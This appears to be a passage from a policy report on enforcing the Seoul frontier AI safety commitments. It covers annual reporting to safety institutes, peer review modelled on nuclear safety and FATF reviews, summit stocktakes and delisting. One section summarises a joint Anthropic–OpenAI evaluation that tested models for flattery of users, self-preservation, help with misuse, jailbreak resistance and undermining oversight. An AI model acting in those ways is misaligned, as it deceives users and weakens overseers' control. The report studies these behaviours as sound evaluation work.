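Under the reconstructed procedure, each signatory would file a report by 1 May each year. It would also send the institute a copy of every statement about an individual model that it publishes under the rewritten clause IV. Like the OECD, the institute could ask for more information between reports.

The report would have a public part and a confidential annex. For the public part, a company could reuse its answers to the OECD questionnaire, which would spare existing participants some duplication. It would then add what that form leaves out:

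- each version of the company's safety framework in force during the year, with the reasons for any change
- every new model it released or put to work internally, and whether the model reached a threshold
- the safeguards it applied, or the work it stopped, when a model did reach one
- the outsiders who tested its models or checked its compliance, and what they found.

Three drafting rules would address the weaknesses in the first OECD reports. Companies would answer each question in the report itself and use links only as support. They would state whether each practice is in use or planned, and give a date. They would also name any auditor who had reviewed the answer.

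The annex would contain whatever clause VII allows a company to withhold from the public. Canada's institute has suggested a similar division for people who evaluate models. As AISI summarises it, evaluators should publish a test's aim and method but withhold dangerous material, such as datasets about chemical weapons or details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. A company could follow the same principle. In the public part, it should name the subject of each omission and give the reason, so that readers can see how much is missing and challenge a company that calls everything a trade secret.

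The company would post the public part on its website and send it to its institute and to the host of the next summit. The host would publish all the reports together. The annex would go to the home institute or, if the country has none in the network, to a body that its government appoints. A company could also choose another willing institute, since home governments are only an example of a trusted actor in clause VII.

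The institute would then have 30 days to check that every question had an answer and that the annex covered every omission. It could also check the few answers it knows about first-hand, such as a company's claim that the institute had helped to test a model. Further checks would take time, and France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking what decision their work will inform. Here that would mean starting with reports in which a model had reached a threshold.

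If a report did not arrive, the institute would send a reminder, wait another 30 days and then list the report publicly as "missing". If a report was vague, the institute would send the company written questions and publish them with the replies, except for confidential details. If the company ignored the questions, the institute would list the report as "incomplete". The institute would pass the file to another body, such as an outside assessor or a panel of other signatories, to grade the report and decide whether the company had broken a pledge. Governments could discuss the results at the next summit. The 30-day periods are placeholders, and no institute has agreed to any of this.

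### Whether the institutes are the right recipients

The institutes have reason to refuse the job. Outside the EU, companies give them access to unreleased models voluntarily, and a company that an institute had publicly embarrassed might offer less access next time. Early access to a dangerous model is probably more useful than a well-kept list of reports, so an institute could reasonably decline to risk it. CAISI also does not present itself as a supervisor. In February 2026, NIST described its testing work as done "in close concert with industry" and promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026).

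The procedure reduces this problem by giving the institute clerical duties. The institute can record that a report did not arrive by 1 May without making any judgement about safety, and it has less reason to fear a quarrel with one company if it applies the same rule to everyone. The OECD already does similar work. The procedure helps less with vague reports, because someone has to decide which answers need more questions, and a cautious institute might ask very few. The procedure also assumes that companies will send sensitive information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no commitment by Meta to notify a government if one of its models crossed a red line.

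An independent nonprofit, which has no access to lose, could handle the public part of the work but probably not the annex. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman who introduced the November bill, argues that outside organisations that test models lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. The same concern applies to the annex, because a company is unlikely to send details of how it guards its model weights to a group without secure systems.

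Governments can also change what an institute does or withdraw what it has published. On 5 May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would give the American centre new models for security testing before release. It later deleted the web page with the announcement. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, the link first returned an error message and then led to the centre's general website, which did not include details of the arrangement. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions from Reuters, and the companies did not comment.

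The deletion removed the official public description of what three companies had agreed to do, which is the minimum that any accountability mechanism needs. It does not prove that the testing stopped, and The Next Web thought the arrangement probably remained in place. In a second case soon afterwards, the White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary testing framework, but disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News later found that the White House had still not released the text (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

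If the company, the institute and the summit host all published the same report, no single government could remove it from public view. A government could still order its institute to ignore the annexes. Sending each annex to a second institute would help, but it would also give spies another target. Some US officials already worry that government access to unreleased models creates the same risk. It seems reasonable to publish the public part in several places and let the company decide whether to send its annex to a second institute.

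Another difficulty is that China does not belong to the institutes' network. Velasco and colleagues warned that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China might feel excluded and take less part, which would damage the summits' legitimacy. Using the OECD instead would not help, because it accepts reports only from organisations in its member countries and certain partner jurisdictions, and China is not among them. China also does not regard the OECD as a legitimate forum for global governance, according to Dennis and colleagues, whereas it considers itself a founding member of the summit series.

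The summit host is therefore a better recipient for the public part. Neither Switzerland nor the United Arab Emirates, the next two hosts, belongs to the network, so a Chinese company could file its report without dealing with the network. For the annex, the phrase "appointed body" in clause VII would let the Chinese government name its own recipient. Chinese companies are used to reporting to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists rules that require providers of generative AI to inform regulators when they find illegal content or misuse. These rules show that such reporting is feasible, but they do not replace it because they cover different matters from the Seoul thresholds.

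Other governments could not tell whether a Chinese body or CAISSI had read the annexes it received, which is one reason to put as much as possible in the public part. A more basic problem is that none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI) has yet published the safety framework it would have to report on.

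## Peer review among signatories

Once a company has filed its report and an institute has confirmed that it is complete, somebody still has to judge whether the company kept its promises. The other participants could do this through peer review. AI companies could examine each other's safety frameworks and test results, or governments could examine how well other governments hold their companies to the pledges. Companies understand the technology better, but governments have more power to impose consequences for a bad result.

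No one seems to have proposed either arrangement in detail at the AI summits. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* points to a model for AI in the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to develop standards against money laundering. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats nuclear governance as a blueprint and mentions peer review between nuclear states in a footnote. The review cycle below is therefore reconstructed from these two precedents.

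Companies came fairly close to peer review at the November 2024 conference on safety frameworks. UK AISI invited about 100 people and encouraged Seoul signatories to submit existing or draft frameworks for discussion. Discussing a framework is a good way to pick up ideas, but it is very different from judging whether a company follows it.

### A mild precedent and a harsher one

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, has 98 members, which meet in Vienna about every three years to review each other's reports on the safety of civil nuclear plants. For the April 2026 meeting, reports were due on 1 September 2025, other members' questions by 15 December and answers by 16 March 2026. The members worked in seven groups. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), the countries with the most reactors each go to a different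 group, and the other nuclear countries are assigned by lot. An official with no national interest in the group drafts a review of each country, and the group agrees on the text by consensus. The country under review belongs to the group, so it can presumably hold up a finding it dislikes.

The public learns little about any one country. The published summary does not link safety concerns to named members, and journalists may attend only the opening session and the adoption of the summary. Each national report becomes public 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects.

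The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety names members that neglect the procedure. Thirteen filed no report, 11 filed late and 33 asked no written questions. The missing reports are less alarming because none of those 13 members has a nuclear power plant, but China, which has one of the world's largest fleets of reactors, filed late. Members put 5,481 written questions to each other and left only 79 unanswered. The meeting responded to the absentees by encouraging fuller participation and asking for more training. Some of these weaknesses are old. In 2010, *Nuclear Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), recorded concerns about limited public access, countries without the resources to take part fully, and reports with no measures of progress.

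FATF sends five or six expert assessors, mostly from other member countries, to spend about three weeks in the country under review. FATF (2022) set out this procedure in April 2022, and the revised rules have applied since the fifth round of evaluations began in 2024, though some details may have changed in between. The assessors can meet banks and other businesses without an official in the room. The country has to prove that it has the required laws and that they work, and the assessors rate it on both. The country then has four weeks to comment on a first draft of the report. Reviewers who come from different countries than the assessors check the second draft for errors and inconsistencies. When the report reaches the full membership, FATF changes the text only by consensus, so a country that objects to a rating needs the other members to agree to change it.

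FATF supervises countries more closely when their poor ratings reach set thresholds. A single "non-compliant" rating is enough for a stricter follow-up, and a country with 15 or more poor ratings goes to a special review group. A country with a large enough financial sector then has about a year to improve before FATF may name it publicly. If it still makes too little progress, FATF can ask its members to have their banks apply extra checks, and later to take countermeasures. FATF also reviews countries that refuse to take part or to publish their results.

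FATF is harsher mainly because its findings are public and banks act on them. The nuclear process has no equivalent of the banks to act on its findings. Its mildness has some value, though, because countries might be less candid if every admission could cost them money. In 2026 the groups recorded 164 "challenges", meaning difficult issues or weaknesses to fix, and according to the guidelines, the country under review has often identified these itself.

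### One review cycle for AI companies

The right-hand column below adapts the two precedents to the Seoul signatories. Its dates are placeholders, and it starts from the annual report that each signatory would file on 1 May.

| Step | Nuclear safety | FATF | Reconstructed company review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | National report, about seven months before the meeting | Evidence on laws and results, before the visit | The 1 May report, with the company's own verdict on each clause: kept, broken or unclear |
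| Choice of reviewers | Groups of about 14 countries, partly by lot | Five or six experts, mostly from other members | Two signatories drawn by lot on 1 June, and a chair from outside the industry |
| Questions | Any member may ask in writing | Written questions, then a visit | Written questions from any signatory by 15 July, then interviews with staff |
| Reply | Written answers a month before the meeting | Comments on two drafts | Written answers by 31 August, then four weeks to comment on a draft |
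| Findings | Agreed by consensus; public summary names no country | Rated report, published under the country's name | A verdict on each clause by 1 December, published with the company's reply |
| Follow-up | Progress report at the next meeting | Usually three years to fix the main faults, with closer supervision for poor ratings | A deadline for each fault, and proof of the repair in the next 1 May report |

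The dispute over the coding model that xAI released in August 2025 shows how peer review might work. A reviewer would have asked xAI where its safety framework exempted coding models from its limit on lying. The panel would then have published the question, xAI's answer and its own verdict. By the following May, xAI would have had to either write the exemption into its framework, where critics could attack it, or accept that the limit covered coding models too.

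The review cycle has to be much shorter than its precedents because companies replace their models within months. The nuclear members meet every three years, and FATF aims for five to eleven years between full evaluations of a country. An annual review is feasible only if it stays narrow, for instance by following one model per company from its test results to the decision to release it. Even then, the review of reports filed in May 2027 would not finish before the Geneva summit in June, so the first verdicts would be ready for the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates.

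There are also few suitable reviewers. METR counts published safety frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, and it would be odd for a company without one to judge a company that has one. If each of those 12 received a full review from two of the others every year, each would carry out two reviews a year, which seems manageable. Reviewing the other eight would take less work, since none has a framework that METR counts. The draw would also have to exclude companies with a financial interest in the result. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in several AI developers, so the pool for some reviews would be small.

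Reviewers would need a common checklist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* offers one, with 65 weighted criteria that draw on practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. One chair should still read all the drafts, because the nuclear groups had checklists for deciding which practices to commend in 2026 and members noticed that the groups judged differently. The 65 criteria assess the quality of the written framework, but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its framework, so reviewers also need internal records.

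### When governments review governments

Both precedents are reviews between states, so their procedures would fit a review between governments more easily. But there would be little to review, because the Seoul commitments are promises by companies and don't commit governments to supervise anyone. Governments would first have to adopt a short standard of their own, such as a duty to collect each company's report, pursue missing reports and publish what they did about failures.

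FATF's two ratings would work well for reviewing summit commitments. One would cover whether a government has the necessary powers and procedures, and the other whether it uses them. A government that legally required companies to follow their safety frameworks would earn a good first rating. Its second rating would depend on how the authorities responded when a company appeared to break that law.

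Only six countries are home to a Seoul signatory, but other governments could still serve as reviewers. Countries without nuclear power plants do this in the nuclear process, where they make up 61 of the 98 members. The US government would have to answer for more than half of the companies, so the review would depend heavily on its willingness to take part.

Governments could also include their companies in the reviews. The IAEA recommends that plant operators help write the national reports and attend the review meetings, with the regulator leading the delegation. In an AI version, companies could answer technical questions while governments account for the follow-up. This is probably the better long-term design, because governments can attach consequences to a bad review. A review among companies could start sooner, since it needs only their consent.

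### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The nearest thing to a review between companies took place in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which tested for flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with human misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. These tests used simulated situations with some external safeguards switched off.

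According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, including requests about making drugs. However, ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) lists o4-mini, along with o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, among the models that resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. The same model could therefore look safe or unsafe depending on who chose the test.

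The exercise is still encouraging, because two direct competitors gave each other access and one published unflattering results about the other. But it was much narrower than a review under the Seoul commitments. The companies chose their own tests and examined models already on the market. They looked at how the models behaved, which does not show whether either company had followed its safety framework. The findings also dated quickly, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time they came out.

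Companies can do some of this review without a partner. In another 2025 study, presented by Anthropic, researchers from its fellowship programme and Thinking Machines Lab compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 scenarios. The scenarios forced a model to choose between competing principles, and the models often responded very differently. Such research can reveal problems in a rival's public models, but it does not give the reviewers access to the records that would show why the rival released them.

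### Leniency between rivals

A company that expects to be reviewed next year has a reason to review others leniently this year. Drawing reviewers by lot and barring two companies from reviewing each other in the same cycle would make private bargains harder. Publishing the questions would expose reviewers who asked only easy ones. These rules would also help prevent a company from using a review to damage a competitor.

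Choosing reviewers by lot would not help if most of the companies shared the same fault. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or qualified their promises to stop, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. If Google DeepMind were drawn to review OpenAI, it would have to condemn a practice much like its own, and the same would be true of any pair of these four. This seems the most serious objection to company peer review. The best answer is probably to let the company reviewers establish the facts and leave the verdict to the outside chair. That would be less of a peer review, but it would still draw on the companies' knowledge of what to ask.

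A company could instead pay an auditor. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission reviews of whether they follow their safety frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. An auditor doesn't sell a competing model, although it may want the company to hire it again. The panel could accept an audit as evidence and spend its time on what the auditor did not cover.

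### Competition law and trade secrets

Competition law in the United States and the European Union limits what rivals may tell each other, especially about prices and future products. An agreement between rivals to hold back a product can be illegal. Reviewers should therefore assess only released models and past decisions, and never advise a company on whether or when to release its next model. Companies would still want competition authorities to approve the arrangement in advance.

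Trade secrets are harder to protect, because reviewers from a rival company will remember what they read. The precedents offer partial solutions. FATF's assessors sign confidentiality agreements and disclose conflicts of interest, and countries may black out parts of documents. The nuclear members exchange questions and answers through a restricted database. An AI review could also bar reviewers from working on competing models, and let only the chair read the confidential annex that the reviewed company files with an institute. However, company reviewers would then know least about unreleased models, where a broken promise might matter most.

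### China's separate pledges

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a different set of promises, China's AI Safety Commitments, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the pledges, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the effort. Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit, seems to have signed both sets.

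The two texts overlap, sometimes in identical language. In both, companies promise to test models for severe dangers by attacking them as an adversary would, to be open about what models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for safety. The Chinese text goes further on the security of data and critical infrastructure and includes a specific promise on open-source models. The Seoul text centres on red lines and what a company will do if it reaches them. Singer suggests that China, which wants AI to boost its economy, may see red lines as too restrictive.

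A joint review could therefore start with the promises that appear in both texts. For companies that never made the promise to stop, it would leave out clause IV, and each published review should state the omission clearly. Reviewers from the other side would read only the public reports. The Chinese industry alliance could nominate reviewers, which might give the results some weight in China, since Singer notes that the alliance's earlier work fed into Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

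Politics may defeat even this limited version, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* suggests that the two countries have drifted further apart in 2026. But China, Russia and the United States all still attended the nuclear review's April meeting. Chinese companies would probably decline to join a review as harsh as FATF's, because the summits have no banks to put pressure on them. The milder nuclear model is therefore the more realistic starting point for a joint review with China.

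## Holding a stocktake at the next summit

A stocktake is a scheduled public review, at a later summit, of whether companies kept their earlier promises. It would present the findings to ministers, rival companies and journalists at the same time, which matters because reports and reviews have little effect if nobody with influence discusses them. Several groups proposed versions of the idea shortly before the Paris summit, so it has more published support than peer review or reporting to safety institutes. They explained why the summit series needed better follow-up, but said little about how a session would run.

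### What the proposals asked for

In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wanted the summits to become "the definitive global forum for tracking progress on frontier AI safety commitments". Companies would give updates at each summit, which would expose them to public scrutiny. The researchers also hoped that large Chinese companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance would join the Seoul commitments.

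They thought that locking in the existing commitments might matter more than strengthening them. Pressing for too much too quickly could drive participants away, particularly with a new administration taking office in Washington, and later summits could ask for more. This advice looks better now, because in April 2025, two months after Paris, OpenAI issued the version of its framework that makes allowances for competitors' releases. At a stocktake in Delhi, governments could have asked OpenAI how that fitted with what it had promised in Seoul. Locking in a vague text also preserves its vagueness, but the companies' answers would at least show drafters which clauses nobody can assess.

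In its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked the French hosts to collect the signatories' safety frameworks well ahead of the summit and publish them for scrutiny. It also asked the US government to monitor whether companies complied and to "apply appropriate pressure" if they did not. This seems to be the only one of the proposals with a consequence attached, though the institute did not define the pressure. It issued these final recommendations on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, which was too late for the hosts to collect the frameworks well in advance.

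The most detailed proposal for the whole summit series is an early 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In it, Velasco and colleagues recommended an annual summit with a smaller meeting between summits, where ministers and technical staff would track progress on earlier commitments. A small permanent team would work alongside staff appointed by each host. The past, present and future hosts would coordinate as a "troika", an arrangement borrowed from the G20. A core group of governments with significant AI capabilities would handle advanced AI, and the leading companies would join them, perhaps as observers.

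The memo is much clearer about who organises the meetings than about what happens to a company that has not met its commitments. Its longer description of the interim meeting covers technical progress and a scientific report, but doesn't specify who would report on commitments or who would assess those reports.

These proposals are less independent than they appear. GovAI's post had five authors, and four of them also signed the Oxford memo, as did Imane Bello, who led the Future of Life Institute's work on the summit. The memo's 30 signatories included two Google DeepMind employees, several Chinese scholars and Henry de Zoete, who had helped lead the UK's negotiations for Seoul. So the idea had support from people close to the governments and companies that would have to accept it, although signatories did not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

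In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues published an update, *One Year Later*. They found that the series had grown but still relied on informal structures, agendas set by each host and an "ad hoc secretariat", and that this limited the series' long-term effect on policy. They renewed their call for a more durable secretariat and for technical meetings alongside the summits. The hosts are now known up to 2028, so India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates could form a troika immediately.

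The time between summits has become a bigger problem since the first memo. About six months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, nine between Seoul and Paris, and 12 between Paris and Delhi. The gap between Delhi and Geneva will be 16 months. AI companies release several models in that time, so the interim meeting is more useful now than when Velasco and colleagues first suggested it.

### Running the stocktake

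Nobody has published a step-by-step procedure. The reconstruction below combines these proposals with the annual report each signatory would file on 1 May. The dates are placeholders for the Geneva summit of June 2027.

| Step | Who does it | Date | What goes wrong without a secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single register of pledges | The troika | 1 March | Each host keeps its own list, and nobody corrects the old ones |
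| Company reports | Signatories | 1 May | Chasing late reports falls to officials who are busy organising a summit |
| An independent summary | Three outside experts, whom the troika appoints | 11 June | Each host picks new authors with new methods, so nobody can compare the results |
| A question session | Companies, in front of governments and the summary's authors | 21 or 22 June | The host can drop the session or choose a gentle chair |
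| A published result | The host, with copies on the other two hosts' websites | 22 July | Nobody checks whether companies fix what they promised to fix |

The register would record the exact wording of each pledge, the companies that agreed to it, the date each one joined and the date each promise falls due. The register would replace the British web page that is now the official record of the Seoul signatories. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a January 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy blog, suggests a similar central platform to record decisions and action points so that work could continue between summits.

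Whoever keeps the register would have to be selective, because a register of everything announced at summits would be too long to use. After Delhi, Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* described a proliferation of charters, coalitions and platforms that had raised concerns about duplication and poor follow-through. The register could start with the eight Seoul clauses for each of the 20 signatories, a manageable 160 entries, and add the New Delhi commitments later.

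Companies would have no extra paperwork, since they would already have written the reports. The institutes would have their lists of missing reports ready at the start of June, about three weeks before the summit.

The summary is the hardest step to get right. It would spend a page or two on each company, covering what the company claims to have done on each clause, what evidence it has published and what outsiders have found. It would then list the remaining questions. Companies would have a week to correct factual errors in a draft. The summary would also have to state which test it uses, because the differing counts by The Midas Project and METR caused confusion.

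Governments at the summits have already commissioned work from independent experts that continued across several hosts. They launched the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science, at Bletchley. The report appeared in interim form in Seoul and was ready in final form in time for Paris. Grading named companies is more contentious than reviewing research, so the precedent is better evidence that the idea is practical than that it is politically feasible.

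If every signatory had ten minutes, the session would last three hours and twenty minutes, a lot to ask of ministers. It would be better to accept written answers from companies with nothing outstanding and spend the session on the others. The first question for Mistral AI would be when it intends to publish its overdue framework. If a company stayed away, the published result would include the questions it had not answered.

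A host government may want to protect its own companies, so the choice of chair matters. No Seoul signatory is based in Switzerland, which makes Geneva a convenient place to begin. Two are based in the United Arab Emirates, which hosts in 2028, and METR lists no framework from one of them, the Technology Innovation Institute. It would be awkward for an Emirati minister to chair that part of the session, so the troika should appoint a chair from outside all three host governments.

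The host would publish the result as the chair's own account, because if every participant had to agree on the text, any government could remove an embarrassing sentence about a company based in its country. Whenever a company promised to fix something, the troika would enter the promise in the register with a date so that the interim meeting could check it.

### Whether this needs permanent staff

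Velasco and colleagues compared three kinds of secretariat. In the lightest, which resembles the G7's, the host does nearly everything with a small team. This is cheap and flexible, but it can leave inconsistent records and lose knowledge at each handover. The heaviest is an independent body with its own staff and money, which could track commitments between summits and would have some claim to neutrality. Setting it up would require funding and long negotiations, and some governments might not trust the organisation that housed it; for example, China might not trust the OECD.

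They preferred a compromise: a small core team that would serve several summits and would grow only if its workload did. They wanted governments to begin setting it up within six months and to have standard handover procedures within a year. Eighteen months later, their update still described the secretariat as ad hoc.

Velasco and colleagues explain governments' reluctance persuasively. Leaders put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it around their own priorities, and a permanent office with fixed rules would take away some of that freedom. They also describe the summit series as a place for dialogue and consensus-building, without the authority of a formal institution. Even a government that accepts that description could object to paying for an office that records its own companies' failures.

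The stocktake needs only a small office, though. Someone has to maintain the register, send reminders, pay the people who write the summary and bring the list of unfinished business to the next meeting. Two or three people could probably do that for 20 companies. Switzerland could even run a first stocktake using temporary staff, with little risk.

Problems would start with the second stocktake, when a new host would have to reconstruct what each company had promised to fix, using records that another government had kept for its own purposes. The host would also have no obligation to hold the session, and France held none in Paris. A standing team could not force a host to hold the session, but it could still publish the register and the summary.

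### What two partial trials have produced

The conference that the British AI Safety Institute (AISI) and GovAI held in San Francisco in November 2024 was something like a rehearsal for a stocktake. According to AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, signatories could present only part of a framework. The call for submissions followed the structure of the Seoul text and included some difficult questions, such as who should set risk thresholds and how outsiders could assess them. The organisers planned to publish most of the submissions in lightly edited proceedings.

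It was a serious technical meeting. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request lists more than 40 organisations whose researchers were invited, including METR, the EU AI Office and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But the department described it as a closed event, held primarily for signatories. The UK government said its purpose was to exchange ideas on best practice in carrying out the commitments.

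Companies decided whether to present and what to show, and the organisers' call for submissions did not ask anyone to assess whether companies had kept their commitments. The organisers could have tried to arrange this, since GovAI researchers designed a rubric for assessing safety frameworks that same year. The favourable account of companies giving "detailed updates" comes from GovAI, which co-hosted the event. The conference may well have improved some drafts, and companies might have been less open about unfinished work if reviewers had been grading them. But some companies still had not met their commitments when The Midas Project graded them less than three months later.

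The other attempt comes from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with more than 150 partner organisations. In *Building Momentum*, published shortly after the Delhi summit, it promised to track past and future summit commitments and to state "exactly where we stand on implementation". That is very close to what a stocktake needs, but Partnership on AI is a private body and no summit has asked it to do the work.

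In July 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced two projects. The Global AI Progress Hub is a platform where organisations document their own actions, progress and results. A separate annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, is supposed to assess independently whether those actions achieve anything. The first contributors to the hub included BBC StoryWorks and New America's Shangri-La Series on AI for Middle Powers, neither of which builds frontier models. The public will get access in spring 2027, which could be only weeks before the Geneva summit.

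The hub's design makes it a poor substitute for a register of summit pledges, at least at first. According to Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, the organisation will arrange the hub around its own strategic plan, begin with its own partners and later extend it to summit outcomes. The plan focuses on human connection, well-being and shared prosperity, so a company could complete its entry fully and honestly without mentioning whether any of its models had reached a risk threshold.

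The annual report has more potential as a stocktake, because somebody other than the company will write it. A working group with members from inside and outside Partnership on AI's community will guide its method. Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the organisation in 2016, and all five are Seoul signatories. Readers will want to know who in the working group handles those companies and who pays for the work, though these ties don't mean that the report will favour them.

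Some evidence suggests that Partnership on AI's approach can produce unflattering results. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) summarises a study, building on the Partnership's earlier work, of how 13 model providers share information about the effects of their models. Nine of the 13 are Seoul signatories. The study found that several leading organisations were working out what to share and how, while the rest were slow to adopt such practices. It also found that the public knows much more about how people use the models than about how often the models cause harm. The study covers information-sharing in general, not the Seoul commitments, but a similar clause-by-clause comparison for those commitments would give a summit something to discuss.

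### What happened at the Nuclear Security Summits

The Nuclear Security Summits are probably the closest precedent for a stocktake by leaders who have made only voluntary promises. President Barack Obama held the first in Washington in 2010 to help keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Governments brought pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts", and at later summits they presented reports on their own progress. Governments wrote these reports themselves, and the summits had no inspectors to check them.

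The process still produced results. In 2010 Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which terrorists could use in a bomb, by the next summit. The last shipment left in March 2012, days before the leaders met in Seoul. Ukraine had a deadline and an audience, and its task was so clear that no judge had to interpret the promise to decide whether it had been kept.

In 2012 two American nonprofits, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, estimated that governments had completed about 80 per cent of the national pledges from 2010. That compares well with the record of the Seoul signatories on safety frameworks. But each government had chosen its own pledges, so it could promise something easy or something it already planned to do. The high completion rate is therefore weak evidence that governments dealt with the most dangerous material. A country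 could also avoid the questions by not attending, as Russia did in 2016, although it had the world's largest stock of highly enriched uranium.

The Seoul commitments improve on the nuclear pledges because every company agreed to the same text and so cannot choose an easier subject, but many of the clauses are harder to check because they depend on a company's own judgement. It is as easy to establish whether a company has published a framework as whether a shipment has left Ukraine. But whether Anthropic's current policy is compatible with clause IV depends on how one reads the clause, so Anthropic could give a full and truthful answer in Geneva without settling the dispute.

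### How to keep it from becoming a display of successes

Every voluntary exercise described so far, from the OECD's questionnaire to the San Francisco conference, gives the reporting organisation a lot of control over what it presents. Companies with good news will talk about it and the others will talk about something else, so the overall picture can be too favourable even if nobody lies. Without someone to judge what companies report, a stocktake is likely to show mostly successes.

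Some of this can be avoided without appointing a judge. Companies could answer the same questions in the same order, beginning with any model that reached a threshold and any promise they missed. The summary could place findings from The Midas Project, METR and others next to each company's claims, and show which questions the company left blank. With those rules, a stocktake could establish which frameworks exist, when companies changed them and which questions they refused to answer.

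The stocktake would still need someone to judge whether the promise to stop had been kept. The people writing the summary could do this, but they would have only six weeks with the reports and no access to the confidential annexes. Waiting for the verdicts from the company reviews would probably be better. The Geneva summit would then cover the facts and leave the verdicts to the 2028 summit.

GovAI's worry about asking for too much too soon applies here, because companies that would be willing to answer questions may refuse to attend if they expect a public verdict. That is a reason for the stocktake to cover only the facts at first, provided that governments agree at the outset when verdicts will begin. Otherwise companies would have a strong incentive to keep the stocktake in its easier form.

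## Removing companies from the list and other consequences

If a stocktake finds that a company has broken its promise, the company suffers only some embarrassment unless a further consequence follows. The easiest consequence for summit governments to impose is delisting, which means removing the company from the official list of signatories. Delisting requires no new law and very little money. But the Seoul commitments don't provide for it, so governments would first have to settle who decides, on what grounds and after how much warning.

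### An official list without exits

The update log on the UK government's page records no changes to the list except the late additions of February 2025, which are unnamed. It shows no removals or marks for lateness, so Inflection AI, which has published no safety framework, apparently has the same standing on the list as Anthropic.

It isn't clear who could remove a company from the list. The eight clauses in AGORA's copy of the commitments contain nothing about withdrawal, removal or penalties. The UK government can edit its own website, but it presented the commitments as secured jointly with South Korea, so removing a company alone would mean overriding a partner. A joint decision would also be awkward, because South Korea would have to judge Samsung, which has no framework that METR counts.

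Deleting a company's name would also make the list less accurate, because the list records who agreed to the commitments, and Mistral AI did agree in May 2024. Anyone could still find the original 16 names in the copy that AGORA collected that September. Removing a name without explanation would leave outsiders guessing, as they did when the US Commerce Department removed its page on testing agreements. The Next Web thought that deletion mattered most as a signal, but a signal is a poor way to announce that a company has broken a promise. It would be better to keep every name and add a column for each company's current status, with dates and reasons.

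The British government has shown little interest in imposing such consequences. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models for testing before release. By late April 2024, three had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

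Nobody appears to have published a proposal for delisting Seoul signatories. The closest is a February 2025 remark by Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project that governments and civil society must stop companies from "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" they don't keep. He didn't say how, so any delisting procedure would have to be adapted from ones used elsewhere.

### How the UN Global Compact expels companies

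The UN Global Compact is a voluntary United Nations initiative whose members promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Each company must report its progress every year. Under the original penalties, which date from 2004, a company that missed one deadline was listed on the Compact's website as "non-communicating", according to CSRwire. If it missed two in a row it became "inactive", and after a year of inactivity the Compact removed it. The Compact removed the first 394 companies in January 2008.

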